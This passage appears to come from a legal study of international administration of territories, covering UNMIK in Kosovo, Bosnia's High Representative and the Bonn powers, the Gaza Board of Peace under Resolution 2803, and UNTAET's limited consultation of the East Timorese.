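The Council was more explicit about East Timor than about Kosovo. Resolution 1272 of 25 October 1999 gave the UN mission there all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice. It also endorsed a Special Representative with power to enact new laws and to amend, suspend or repeal old ones. The Council told the mission to consult the East Timorese closely, and its head, the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello, set up councils that could advise him but not overrule him.

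The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter for both missions. It first determines under Article 39 that a situation threatens international peace. It may then impose measures short of force, such as sanctions, under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 103 makes UN members' obligation to carry out its decisions prevail over their other treaties. None of these articles mentions governing territory. The trusteeship system was meant for that, but Article 78 closes it to territories that have become UN members. Lawyers therefore usually rely on Article 41 and treat the measures it lists as examples. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had read the article this way in 1995, when it upheld the Council's power to create it.

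Lawyers disagree about whether the law of occupation also applied. The arguments against are that the UN has not joined the Geneva Conventions, that Yugoslavia had accepted the mission (though under bombardment), and that the Council had ordered changes an occupant could not make, such as building new institutions of self-government. On the other hand, people need protection from a foreign administrator for the same reasons they need it from a foreign general. The UN did not regard itself as an occupant in Kosovo. Where the mandate required something different, Article 103 of the UN Charter probably freed it from the duty to respect existing law under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations. But UNMIK also departed from that duty on some questions the mandate did not settle.

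### Which law was in force

At first UNMIK did roughly what Article 43 requires of an occupant. Kouchner's first regulation kept the laws that had applied in Kosovo before 24 March 1999, the day NATO began bombing, unless they conflicted with human rights standards, the mandate or UNMIK's own regulations.

Many Albanian judges and lawyers refused to apply those laws. Serbia had ended Kosovo's autonomy in March 1989 and then used new laws to dismiss Albanians from their jobs and restrict their property dealings. To these judges, the UN was reimposing the law of the government whose forces had just driven hundreds of thousands of people out of Kosovo. Some applied the older Kosovo criminal code in defiance of the regulation.

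Kouchner gave way on 12 December 1999. Under UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/24* (1999), the applicable law became UNMIK's regulations together with the law in force on 22 March 1989, the day before Kosovo's assembly voted under pressure to give up most of its autonomy. Judges could use later laws to fill gaps if those laws were not discriminatory. UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/25* (1999) repealed the earlier rule. Kouchner backdated both changes to 10 June, so the law he had told courts to apply since July was treated as never having applied under UN rule. Criminal defendants had some protection because they were entitled to whichever version of the law was milder.

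An occupant could have defended part of this change. Courts cannot work if their judges refuse to apply the law, so an occupant in that position is close to being "absolutely prevented" from respecting it. An occupant may also suspend discriminatory laws that obstruct the Fourth Geneva Convention. But Article 43 would not normally allow it to bring back a legal system from ten years earlier when it could have struck out the offending provisions. The Chapter VII mandate is a better basis for the change, since it required UNMIK to protect human rights and maintain civil law and order. Most of the people who had to live under the law also wanted the change, but many Kosovo Serbs saw it as a sign that the UN was detaching the territory from Serbia.

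### Selling firms that nobody clearly owned

Under Yugoslav socialism, many firms legally belonged to society as a whole rather than to the state, and their workers managed them. Kosovo had several hundred of these socially owned enterprises in 1999, and most were idle or in debt. Investors would not put money into a firm whose owner they could not identify.

UNMIK's first regulation allowed the mission to "administer" the property of Yugoslavia and Serbia in Kosovo, and an amendment in 2000 extended this to socially owned property. The word recalls the "administrator and usufructuary" of Article 55 of the Hague Regulations. UN lawyers in New York doubted at first that the power to administer a firm included the power to sell it.

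In June 2002 Kouchner's German successor Michael Steiner nevertheless created the Kosovo Trust Agency. It moved firms' assets into new companies and sold the shares. A fifth of the proceeds went to the workers, and the agency held the rest in trust for creditors and for anyone who could later prove ownership. Buyers received 99-year leases on the firms' land. Sales began in 2003, stopped that autumn because of legal doubts, and resumed in 2005. Serbia objected throughout that a temporary administration could not dispose of property that had lawful owners, some of them in Serbia.

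A usufructuary may not sell the property it manages, even if it keeps the proceeds in a bank. UNMIK's sales are easier to justify if it is judged as a trustee, because private trustees may often sell a decaying asset and hold the proceeds for the beneficiary. Kosovo's elected leaders also wanted the sales. The trust fund protected people with claims to the firms, but a later government could not undo the sales and keep the firms public. An administrator with a temporary mandate would normally leave the decision whether to privatise an economy to that government.

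### A mandate without a recipient

In Resolution 1244 the Security Council reaffirmed the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Yugoslavia and promised the people of Kosovo "substantial autonomy" within it. But it offered this autonomy only "pending a final settlement". UNMIK had to facilitate a political process to determine Kosovo's future status, taking into account the accords drafted at Rambouillet in early 1999. The accords provided for an international meeting after three years to work out a final settlement, based partly on the will of the people. In a final stage, UNMIK would oversee the transfer of authority to "institutions established under a political settlement".

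The Council did not decide whose institutions those would be. Serbia could expect to regain control of Kosovo, since it formally remained sovereign there, and Kosovo's Albanians could point to Rambouillet. This vagueness helped to win Russia's vote, but it left the administrators preparing to hand over power without knowing to whom. In East Timor the Council had welcomed the result of the 1999 vote and accepted that the people wanted a transition to independence, so Vieira de Mello knew who would succeed him.

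The Council established UNMIK for an initial twelve months, after which it would continue unless the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member can veto a decision to end it.

From 2002 Steiner and his successors followed a policy of "standards before status", which required Kosovo to show progress on matters such as the rule of law and minority rights before talks on its future. In March 2004 Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and UN property, and 19 people died. Talks on Kosovo's status opened in Vienna in February 2006, and in March 2007 the UN's envoy, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, proposed independence under international supervision. Russia blocked the plan in the Security Council. Kosovo's leaders declared independence on 17 February 2008, and Serbia still claims the territory. In July 2010 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that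 the declaration had not violated international law, partly because Resolution 1244 had left Kosovo's final status open.

### An elected assembly with reserved powers above it

Kouchner began sharing administrative work with Kosovo's political parties through a joint structure in January 2000. The Special Representative "retains legislative and executive authority" (UNMIK, 2000), so the parties could help run departments but could not decide policy against his wishes.

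The UN then wrote a constitution for Kosovo after consulting local representatives. UNMIK's *Constitutional Framework for Provisional Self-Government* (2001) was meant to develop "meaningful self-government in Kosovo pending a final settlement". In November 2001, voters elected a 120-member Assembly, with 10 seats set aside for Serbs and 10 for other minorities. The Assembly could legislate on subjects such as education, health and agriculture.

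Under the Framework, the Special Representative kept final authority over budget limits, monetary policy, the appointment of judges and prosecutors, public and socially owned property, policing and foreign relations. Laws took effect only when he promulgated them. He could dissolve the Assembly if Kosovo's institutions acted against Resolution 1244, and he could intervene whenever their actions were inconsistent with the resolution or the Framework. The Assembly could ask him to amend the Framework but could not amend it alone.

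The first serious conflict between the Assembly and the UN administration was over Kosovo's border with Macedonia. In February 2001 Yugoslavia and Macedonia had signed a border agreement that, according to Kosovo's Albanian leaders, gave away some 2,500 hectares of Kosovo's territory, including farmland. On 23 May 2002 the Assembly adopted a resolution on protecting Kosovo's territorial integrity. Steiner declared it null and void the same day. The next day the Security Council deplored the resolution and agreed with him that the Assembly's decisions on matters outside its competence had no legal effect.

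Steiner had good legal grounds, because the Framework reserved foreign relations to him and Resolution 1244 preserved Yugoslavia's sovereignty. But this meant that the government in Belgrade could settle Kosovo's border although it no longer ruled there, while Kosovo's elected assembly could not even express an opinion with legal effect. Because the Security Council had not decided who Kosovo would belong to, only Yugoslavia and the UN could represent it on the question. Kosovo and Macedonia finished marking the border themselves in 2009.

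The Special Representative did not annul the much more important declaration of independence in 2008. In 2010 the ICJ took his silence as evidence that he did not regard the declaration as an act of the provisional institutions he supervised. In the Court's view, those who issued it had acted as representatives of the people, outside the framework of the interim administration. This is a generous interpretation, since they were mostly members of the same Assembly, meeting in the same building. The Special Representative was also in a difficult position, because the Security Council was divided and most of the Western governments with the most influence in Kosovo supported independence.

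### The Bonn powers in Bosnia

Bosnia's High Representative holds similar powers over an independent state with its own elected governments. The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 ended the Bosnian war and divided the country into two largely autonomous parts, the Federation of Bosniaks and Croats and the Serb-majority Republika Srpska. The warring parties agreed to give a High Representative final authority to interpret the agreement's civilian provisions. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations that oversees the agreement, selects the High Representative.

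In the first two years, nationalist politicians obstructed much of the agreement, and the High Representative could do little but urge them to cooperate. At a meeting in Bonn in December 1997, the Peace Implementation Council welcomed his intention to make binding decisions when the parties could not agree and to act against officials who broke their commitments. Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) describes these "Bonn powers" as allowing the High Representative to impose legislation and remove public officials when he considers it necessary.

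The legal basis is weaker in Bosnia than in Kosovo. The Bosnian parties had consented to an official with authority to interpret an agreement, and dismissing a president goes well beyond interpreting a text. The Peace Implementation Council could not expand its official's powers over a state that had not agreed to the change. Supporters answer that authority to interpret is useless if a party can ignore the interpretation, and that the UN Security Council expressed support for the Bonn conclusions the month they were adopted.

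High Representatives imposed a citizenship law, a common currency design, a flag and uniform vehicle number plates. The old plates had revealed which side a driver came from, which made it dangerous to cross the former front lines. High Representatives then began removing elected politicians. On 5 March 1999 the Spanish diplomat Carlos Westendorp removed Nikola Poplašen, a nationalist elected president of Republika Srpska six months earlier. Westendorp accused him of obstructing the will of the entity's parliament in a long dispute over who should be prime minister. Poplašen had tried to dismiss the incumbent, Milorad Dodik, whom Western governments then considered a moderate.

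In the largest purge, on 30 June 2004, the British politician Paddy Ashdown removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials, including the speaker of Republika Srpska's parliament. He acted because Republika Srpska had not arrested Radovan Karadžić and other men indicted by the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The officials had no hearing before an independent body and no court to appeal to.

### The Venice Commission and the administrators' defence

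In a March 2005 opinion, the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, accepted that the Bonn powers had benefited Bosnia after the war. But it found that letting an unelected foreign official make a state's laws was incompatible in principle with democracy and with the state's sovereignty, and became harder to justify with each year of peace. It also warned that politicians have less reason to compromise when they can expect someone else to take unpopular decisions.

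The Commission criticised dismissals more strongly. Removing someone from office and barring them from politics affects their individual rights, so the decision needs a fair procedure, evidence about that person and a way to appeal. The Commission recommended that the High Representative phase out the powers and, in the meantime, submit dismissals to a panel of independent lawyers.

The administrators defended their powers by pointing first to Bosnia's constitution, which gave each of the three main ethnic groups vetoes over decisions. Leaders who had gained from the war could use these to prevent refugees from returning. In October 1999 the Austrian diplomat Wolfgang Petritsch, then High Representative, imposed laws that strengthened owners' right to recover homes that others had occupied. By the end of 2004, local authorities had decided most of the roughly 200,000 claims. Few of these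 families would have recovered their homes if the decision had depended on the parties that had expelled them. Ashdown also argued that the High Representative's office should use its powers to build institutions that would make the office unnecessary.

This is a good defence of the property laws, which enforced a right that the Dayton agreement had already granted and gave the High Representative no further power. It is weaker for the dismissals of June 2004, because the failure to arrest Karadžić did not show what each of the 60 officials had done. Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin, of the research group European Stability Initiative, were more critical in their 2003 article "Travails of the European Raj". They compared the office to British rule in India and argued that emergency powers had become the ordinary way to govern a country that was no longer in an emergency.

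The defence also depends on the powers ending. In 2006 the Peace Implementation Council planned to close the office by mid-2007, but it postponed the closure. In 2008 it set five objectives and two conditions for closing it, known as the "5+2 agenda". One of the conditions is the Council's positive assessment of the situation in Bosnia, so the governments that supervise the office also judge whether Bosnia still needs it.

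### The prosecution of Milorad Dodik

By the 2020s Dodik, whose position as prime minister Westendorp had protected in 1999, was president of Republika Srpska and regularly threatened that it would secede from Bosnia. In June 2023 Republika Srpska's parliament passed laws to stop applying the rulings of Bosnia's Constitutional Court and to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions. Christian Schmidt, a German politician who became High Representative in 2021, annulled both laws on 1 July. He also amended Bosnia's criminal code to make it an offence for an official to disobey the High Representative's decisions. A few days later, Dodik signed decrees putting the annulled laws into effect.

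On 26 February 2025 the Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. The appeal judges upheld the verdict on 1 August, and the electoral commission then ended his presidency. Dodik paid money instead of serving the prison sentence. In November his ally Siniša Karan won the early election to replace him.

This was an improvement on the removal of Poplašen, because Dodik knew the charge, had lawyers, could appeal, and was tried for an offence that existed before he committed it. But Schmidt had created the offence by decree, and it protected his own decisions. Elected legislators never voted on the rule under which Dodik, an elected president, lost his office. Dodik, his supporters and Russia also denied that Schmidt held his post lawfully, because the Security Council had not endorsed his appointment.

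Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. The Peace Implementation Council's Steering Board met in Sarajevo for two days in early June but could not agree on a successor. An American diplomat, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative, and in July he told Čavrag (2026), in *Krišok*, that he held all the office's powers, including the Bonn powers.

Governments disagree about the future of the High Representative's post. Katić's *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* interprets a joint visit by French, German and British ministers, before a new High Representative was chosen, as a message that they wanted to keep the office and the Bonn powers. At the UN Security Council in autumn 2026, the US representative, Tammy Bruce, described success for the High Representative as a secure and sovereign Bosnia, even if that meant closing the post. Russia demanded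 that it close quickly and without conditions, and China's deputy ambassador argued that the Bonn powers were meant for a limited period. These remarks come from *Hladan tuš za političko Sarajevo od najmoćnijih zemalja svijeta na sjednici UN-a*, a report by the Bosnian Serb broadcaster ATV, which presented them as a defeat for Sarajevo.

Bosnians elected a new state presidency on 4 October 2026. After a later meeting of the Steering Board, Crishock urged the country's leaders to form governments and pass a law on state property, an unfinished item on the 5+2 agenda. According to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*, he said he would carry out the full mandate until the board's members agreed on a new High Representative. The powers therefore stay in place while foreign governments disagree, as UNMIK's do while the Security Council is divided.

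### Resolution 2803 and the Board of Peace

In November 2025 the UN Security Council approved a transitional administration for Gaza that is not part of the UN. *Resolution 2803* (2025) endorsed US President Donald Trump's plan to end the war and welcomed the establishment of a Board of Peace, which Trump would chair. The vote was 13 in favour, with Russia and China abstaining (UN Türkiye, 2025).

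Under the resolution, the Board is to supervise a committee of Palestinian technocrats that runs Gaza's public services. The Board and its member states may set up other bodies to handle reconstruction, aid and movement in and out of the territory. They may also deploy an International Stabilization Force, which can use "all necessary measures". The Council asked states to give "full recognition" to the Board's acts, and asked the Board for a written report every six months.

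| | Kosovo (Resolution 1244) | East Timor (Resolution 1272) | Gaza (Resolution 2803) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | UN Special Representative | UN Special Representative | Board of Peace, with a Palestinian committee under it |
| Chapter VII | Named | Named | Not named |
| Power to make laws | Not mentioned | Express | Not mentioned |
| Term | Twelve months, then until the Council decides otherwise | To January 2001; the Council later extended it to May 2002 | To 31 December 2027, unless the Council acts |
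| Who receives power | Left to a political settlement | The East Timorese, who had voted to leave Indonesia | The Palestinian Authority, after it completes reforms |

The missing reference to Chapter VII may matter less than it seems, because the ICJ held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that Council decisions can bind states even outside Chapter VII, depending on the language the Council uses. In Resolution 2803 the Council finds that the situation in Gaza threatens regional peace, "authorizes" the force and "decides" how long the mandate lasts, but it only "welcomes" the Board. The Board's authority to govern Gaza therefore rests on weaker language than UNMIK's, and the resolution gives it no express power to make or repeal laws. The Board could infer such a power, as Kouchner did, but the Council has known since 1999 how to grant it expressly.

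The Board's term is better drafted than Kosovo's. Its mandate lapses at the end of 2027 unless the Council renews it, so a permanent member can veto an extension but cannot use its veto to keep the Board in place. The condition for handing over power is more troubling. The Palestinian Authority must have "satisfactorily completed" its reform programme and be able to take back control "securely and effectively", but the resolution does not say who decides when it has. In practice the Board will probably have the most influence on that judgment. The Council also required the Board to act consistently with "relevant international legal principles" without mentioning the law of occupation. Israel still had an occupant's duties to the extent of its control, and *The Board of Peace* (Wisdorff, 2026) reports that Israeli troops were in at least 60 per cent of Gaza in July 2026.

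### What the Board has adopted

Trump ratified the Board's Charter at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Ratifies Board of Peace in Historic Ceremony* (2026), which describes the Board as an official international organisation. The Council's mandate covers only Gaza, but the text that the United States sent to invited governments, reproduced in The Times of Israel's *'Peace requires departing from institutions that too often failed'*, does not mention Gaza and describes a body that could work on conflicts anywhere.

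The Board of Peace's Charter makes Trump chairman without a fixed term. The Board's decisions need his approval, and he has the final say on what the Charter means. JURIST's *Trump's Board of Peace* (2026) finds no clear precedent for such powers in an international organisation. Kouchner answered to a Secretary-General who could recall him, and Bosnia's High Representative depends on a council of governments. Trump's only comparable superior as chairman is the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

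Palestinians have no seat on the Board of Peace, although Israel does. The Board's *Gaza Executive Board* lists fourteen members, none of them Palestinian, of the body that directs the work in Gaza. They include ministers from Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the head of Egyptian intelligence, several American officials and financiers, and an Israeli-Cypriot businessman. Palestinians serve on the committee below it, led by Ali Shaath, a former deputy minister of the Palestinian Authority. The committee answers to Nickolay Mladenov, a former Bulgarian foreign minister who is now High Representative for Gaza.

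Wisdorff records the argument for the Board that no other plan has comparable political backing or money, and that Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the Emirates joined because they thought it could lead to Palestinian self-determination. Wisdorff also reports analysts' concerns that the chairman controls the budget without independent oversight. In June 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced that the Board would become an international nongovernmental organisation, which critics saw as a way to avoid oversight by Congress. The change would fit badly with Resolution 2803, in which the Council welcomed a body with international legal personality, because NGOs normally have legal personality only under national law. In The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026), Janelle Diller asks whether the UN is really regulating Gaza jointly with the Board or outsourcing its own responsibilities.

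The broadest claim to power is in a document of uncertain status, an unsigned "Resolution No. 2026/1" of the Board, dated 22 January, which the American news organisation Drop Site (2026) obtained in January 2026. It would give the Board's structures full legislative, executive and judicial control over Gaza, with emergency powers. An executive board of nine, most of them American officials or associates of Trump, could "enact new law, or modify or repeal prior" civil and criminal laws. Only people who supported a "deradicalized terror-free Gaza" could take part in governing, rebuilding or delivering aid. The executive board and the High Representative would decide who qualified, subject to Trump's approval.

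Three sources told Drop Site that the contents matched discussions in the United States and Israel, but it could not establish whether the Board had adopted the text. In early February Al-Quds' *Details of Trump's first decision as President of the 'Peace Council'* (2026) described the same decision as already issued. A photograph with a Reuters report by Singh and Lewis (2026) shows Trump holding a signed resolution at the Board's first meeting on 19 February, but does not identify the resolution. The document is therefore best treated as a draft showing what American officials were considering. If the Board did adopt it, the Board would be claiming powers as broad as those UNMIK claimed in 1999, without a Security Council resolution that plainly supports the claim.

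So far the Board has governed very little of Gaza. Donors pledged about $17 billion in February 2026 but had paid almost none of it by July, and Shaath's committee was still in Egypt. On 30 July Palestinian factions accepted the Board's plan for disarming and for handing civilian and security control to the committee. Israel did not sign an agreement to admit the stabilisation force until 29 November, and Kosovo was among the countries that had agreed to take part, according to JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026).

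The Board's second report to the Council, in November 2026, warned that the ceasefire could collapse without swift action, according to AP's *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026). Mladenov told the Council on 30 November that neither Hamas nor Israel had done what it promised and that Israeli strikes were still killing civilians. He had also written to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that the Board might give up its mandate if Israel kept delaying the plan, according to a Haaretz report relayed by Yeni Safak's *Board of Peace warns it could relinquish Gaza mandate, Haaretz reports*. Resolution 2803 names no administration to replace the Board.

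## Consultation without consent in East Timor

On 30 August 1999 the people of East Timor voted on whether to remain in Indonesia, which had invaded the territory in 1975. Indonesia and Portugal, the former colonial power, had agreed in May to let the UN hold the ballot. Voters could accept or reject special autonomy within Indonesia. Ford and Oppenheim report in *Neotrusteeship or Mistrusteeship* (2008) that 98 per cent of the 446,666 registered voters took part. Of these, 344,580 (78.5 per cent) rejected autonomy and 94,388 (21.5 per cent) accepted it.

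The voters chose independence, but nobody asked them to approve the full governing powers that the United Nations Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET) received eight weeks later. Under the May agreement, if voters rejected autonomy, Indonesia would transfer authority to the UN, which would prepare the territory for independence. Voters who knew this could expect a period of UN rule, so the result could be read as consent to it. However, the ballot paper did not mention UN rule, the agreement did not set out its length or powers, and voters could oppose it only by voting for autonomy within Indonesia.

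Sérgio Vieira de Mello, the Special Representative, wrote the UN Security Council's instruction to consult the East Timorese into UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/1 on the Authority of the Transitional Administration* (1999), which also let him appoint or remove any official, including judges. Neither Resolution 1272 nor the regulation covered what should happen if the people he consulted disagreed with him. He dealt with that in the rules for five bodies that he set up over the next two years:

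| Body | Who chose the members | What it could propose or amend | Who could block it | Who could remove members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Consultative Council, December 1999 | Vieira de Mello, after consulting Timorese groups | Recommendations on laws and policy | Vieira de Mello | Vieira de Mello, after consulting the other members |
| Cabinet, July 2000 | Vieira de Mello, after consulting Timorese groups | Policies and draft laws | Vieira de Mello | Vieira de Mello, at his discretion |
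| National Council, July 2000 | Vieira de Mello, after consultation and nominations | Draft laws and amendments | Vieira de Mello | Vieira de Mello, after consulting the other members |
| Constituent Assembly, August 2001 | Voters | The constitution; other laws only if he referred them | Nobody for the constitution; Vieira de Mello for other laws | He had no express power to |
| Council of Ministers, September 2001 | Vieira de Mello, after consulting elected representatives | Policies and draft laws | Vieira de Mello | Vieira de Mello |

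### The National Consultative Council

The East Timorese had leaders the UN could have consulted. The National Council of Timorese Resistance (CNRT), a coalition led by the former guerrilla commander Xanana Gusmão, had campaigned for independence, and its flag marked the independence option on the ballot paper. Before UNTAET began work, the CNRT proposed giving Timorese a modest role in UNTAET's decisions. According to Ford and Oppenheim, Vieira de Mello set the proposal aside when he arrived in November 1999 and chose to recruit a separate local civil service.

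In December Vieira de Mello created an advisory council of fifteen under UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/2 on the Establishment of a National Consultative Council* (1999). Seven members came from the CNRT, three from other political groups and one from the Catholic Church. The other four were Vieira de Mello, who chaired it, and three UN officials he chose. The balance between the CNRT and the other groups had to broadly reflect the ballot, so a vote about Indonesia took the place of an election. Members swore to support UNTAET's work, and he could remove anyone who broke the oath.

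Vieira de Mello told reporters that the council would avoid voting and reach decisions by consensus, according to an AFP report in APSN (1999), a solidarity network's news digest. If reasonable efforts to agree failed, he decided alone. So although a consensus rule usually lets each member block a decision, the eleven Timorese members could not stop a regulation even if they all opposed it.

José Ramos-Horta, a CNRT leader who had shared the 1996 Nobel Peace Prize, refused to join. *The "Empty-Shell" Approach* (Lemay-Hebert 2011) quotes him as saying that he had been powerless outside East Timor for long enough and did not need to be powerless inside it. Gusmão later recalled that the Timorese members were there "to put our rubber stamp on Sergio's regulations".

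### Criticism from inside the mission

Some UN officials made the same complaint. In January 2000 UNTAET had 174 professional staff in the capital, Dili, and 17 in the thirteen districts. Jarat Chopra, who headed its Office of District Administration, resigned in March. He accused senior staff of "Stalinist" and "colonialist" practices and thought the UN had no meaningful timetable for handing over power. Thirteen district administrators then complained in writing of autocratic decisions. Chopra and the administrators had a professional grievance, because headquarters kept staff and authority that the districts needed.

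But other evidence supports their criticism. The CNRT had begun holding village elections in October 1999 and had representatives at every level, although UN officials often described East Timor as an "empty shell" in which no institutions had survived. According to Lemay-Hebert, leaked UNTAET reports from two districts praised the CNRT as efficient and trusted, and noted its importance in distributing aid. Both reports nevertheless recommended that UNTAET take over this role, in one case so that people would see UNTAET as the authority. So the UN was competing with local authority as well as filling a gap. The UN's development agency had warned in 1999 that this would be the fourth foreign administration in sixty years, and had said its main aim should be to make itself redundant.

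In his 2001 article "Benevolent Despotism", the lawyer Joel Beauvais argued that UNTAET's two tasks, governing the territory and preparing its people to govern themselves, called for different methods. For example, a foreign official who drafts a budget alone may finish it sooner, but no East Timorese learns to draft the next one.

### The shared cabinet and the appointed legislature

By spring 2000 the criticism had persuaded Vieira de Mello to change course. He reportedly said that under a shared government the UN would no longer be a "punching bag" but would "share the blows" with the East Timorese. On 14 July he signed two regulations that the National Consultative Council had approved that day, according to *SRSG's speech/ Radio UNTAET interview on new Cabinet* (Vieira de Mello, 2000).

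UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/23 on the Establishment of the Cabinet* (2000) created a cabinet of eight ministers. Timorese ministers ran internal administration, infrastructure, economic affairs and social affairs, while foreigners ran police, justice, finance and political affairs, according to Green Left's *UNTAET to form 'cabinet'*. Under the regulation, the cabinet decided by majority, Vieira de Mello broke ties, and no decision took effect until he approved it. Ramos-Horta joined as foreign minister that autumn, which gave the Timorese a majority of five to four, but decisions still needed Vieira de Mello's approval.

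The second regulation replaced the consultative council with a National Council of 33 members, all Timorese. The CNRT had seven seats, other parties three, religious communities three, civic groups seven and the districts thirteen. The public could nominate candidates for the civic and district seats, according to UNTAET's *Selection of National Council*, though Vieira de Mello made the appointments. Under UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/24 on the Establishment of a National Council* (2000), the members elected their own speaker, decided by majority, normally met in public and could summon ministers for questioning. They could also draft laws, which Vieira de Mello approved if, "in his sole discretion", he found them consistent with his mandate.

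These were gains over the first council. In January 2001, for example, the cabinet amended a draft law creating a defence force and sent it to the National Council, according to UN Peacekeeping's *Cabinet Approves Regulations on Defence Force and the Registration of Political Parties* (2001). But these gains were limited. Two months later, the National Council voted against a draft regulation on commissions to gather the public's views on the constitution, and Vieira de Mello used his power to issue directives to set up commissions anyway.

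Timorese leaders were already dissatisfied. In October 2000 Gusmão said he did not want to inherit a system in which East Timorese "give their consent as observers rather than the active players". In December Timorese ministers threatened to resign, calling themselves "caricatures of ministers in a government of a banana republic", with no power or resources. A UN spokeswoman said their concerns were legitimate, and they stayed in office. Lemay-Hebert adds that local leaders avoided responsibility for the UN's failures by continuing to attack it. Vieira de Mello had given them a reason to do this by offering to share the blame with them but not the final decision.

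### The UN's defence

Nobody in East Timor held elected national office in 1999, and the UN could not have organised a fair election immediately. Militias and Indonesian forces had driven much of the population from their homes, about 250,000 people were in Indonesian West Timor, and most buildings were in ruins. UN officials also worried that giving power to the CNRT would favour one group before voters could choose among parties. Ford and Oppenheim cite former UN officials who attributed the concentration of power mainly to the need for speed, because building agreement with local leaders takes time and donors expect quick results.

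Urgency is a good justification for the first months, when people needed food and shelter, but a weaker one for the middle of 2000, when villagers were already electing councils to spend World Bank grants. The fear of favouring the CNRT also had some basis, since Fretilin, its largest party, left the coalition in 2000 and the CNRT dissolved itself the next year. That is a reason not to make the CNRT the government, but it does not explain why a council that included the CNRT's rivals could not block a law.

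Peter Galbraith, the American diplomat who was UNTAET's minister for political affairs, argued that neither Vieira de Mello nor UN headquarters ever overturned a decision of the transitional government. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears, because Vieira de Mello chaired the cabinet and ministers knew his objections before they voted. He also went ahead with the commissions on the constitution after the National Council had voted against them. Galbraith's stronger example is that Vieira de Mello resisted proposals to have experts write the constitution and left it to an elected assembly, giving up control over the most important decision about the country's future.

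### An elected assembly under an unelected administrator

Voters elected the Constituent Assembly on 30 August 2001, the second anniversary of the ballot. Fretilin won 55 of the 88 seats. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2001/2 on the Election of a Constituent Assembly* (2001) required 60 votes to adopt a constitution, so Fretilin needed support from other members. Vieira de Mello could not reject the text, and the Assembly needed his consent only if it wanted parts of the constitution to apply before independence.

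The Assembly had much less power over ordinary laws. It considered only the drafts that Vieira de Mello referred to it, whereas the appointed National Council had been able to write its own. The power to draft laws now belonged to a new Council of Ministers. All its members were Timorese, and its chief minister, Mari Alkatiri of Fretilin, chaired it instead of Vieira de Mello. UN News' *East Timor swears in new transitional government* (2001) counted ten members from Fretilin, three from the Democratic Party and eleven independents. But UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2001/28 on the Establishment of the Council of Ministers* (2001) made the ministers accountable to Vieira de Mello, and their decisions had no effect without his approval. They also could not make agreements with other states, although Timorese ministers had already taken part in the petroleum talks with Australia. According to a journalist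 whom Lemay-Hebert cites, nobody laughed when Vieira de Mello joked to the National Council before the election, "You won't be getting rid of me that easily."

In January 2002 the Assembly voted to become the national parliament at independence, without a new election. The regulation allowed this if the constitution provided for it. According to Green Left's *Campaign launched for new elections*, election monitors, Timorese organisations and many parties complained that voters had not understood this when they chose the Assembly. Alkatiri refused to hold new elections, saying they would provoke crises. So the voters' consent to their first parliament was also incomplete, though by then their elected representatives made the decision.

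The Assembly adopted the constitution in March 2002. It then used an amendment submitted by Vieira de Mello to extend its own powers to cover the last two months of UN rule (UNTAET, 2002). Gusmão won the presidency in April with 82.7 per cent of the vote, and East Timor became independent on 20 May.

### From being heard to authorising the ruler

East Timor's institutions gave people different degrees of influence, which the word "participation" tends to blur. People are heard if the ruler must listen to them but may do as it likes, as with the National Consultative Council. They take part in a decision if they help to draft it or vote on it, as the Timorese ministers did in the cabinet. They hold a veto if nothing can happen without their agreement. They authorise a ruler if they decide whether it governs them and on what terms. The East Timorese used this power against Indonesia in 1999,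 but they never had it over the UN.

In her 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation without any assurance of influence as a form of tokenism. Gusmão used the same word about the UN in his speech of October 2000. But being heard has some value even without a veto. Vieira de Mello reorganised his government in 2000 because Timorese leaders complained, and the ministers' threat to resign carried weight because he would have found it hard to defend a shared government without them. The Timorese leaders' influence depended on his need for their cooperation, so it was weakest where the UN could act alone.

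A veto would have protected the East Timorese from unwanted laws but would not have let them choose their government. It also favours existing law. UNTAET had kept most Indonesian law, apart from some repressive statutes and the death penalty, so a deadlock would have left the former occupant's rules in place. An elected body with the power to pass laws over Vieira de Mello's objection would have been more useful, but the Security Council had given him final authority.

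In his 2000 paper "How Not to Run a Country", Vieira de Mello described his role as "benevolent despotism". He thought it was still unclear how the UN could govern fairly with absolute powers in a society recovering from war. In August 2000 he told the CNRT's congress that the mission had not involved the Timorese as much as they were entitled to. If they were entitled to take part, consultation should not have been his to grant or limit as he chose.

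The UN could have asked for authorisation once most refugees had returned, for example by inviting the Constituent Assembly to approve or limit Vieira de Mello's remaining powers. The closest the Assembly came to this was a motion in November 2001 affirming that the UN would transfer sovereignty on 20 May 2002, which passed by 68 votes to 2, according to UN Peacekeeping's *Assembly sets first presidential elections for early April* (2001). By endorsing that date, elected representatives implicitly accepted six more months of UN rule. But they did not vote on Vieira de Mello's powers, and Resolution 1272 would not have obliged the UN to leave if they had demanded that it go at once.

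## Human rights treaties, immunity and outside review

Neither the Hague Regulations nor the Fourth Geneva Convention provides a court where an individual can sue an occupant. Some human rights treaties do provide a court for individual complaints. The European Convention on Human Rights requires each member state to secure the rights of everyone within its jurisdiction, and people whose rights a state violates can take it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments are binding. This helps people under foreign rule only if the treaties apply outside a state's own borders, and people under UN rule only if someone can be sued for what the UN does.

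### Treaties that follow a state abroad

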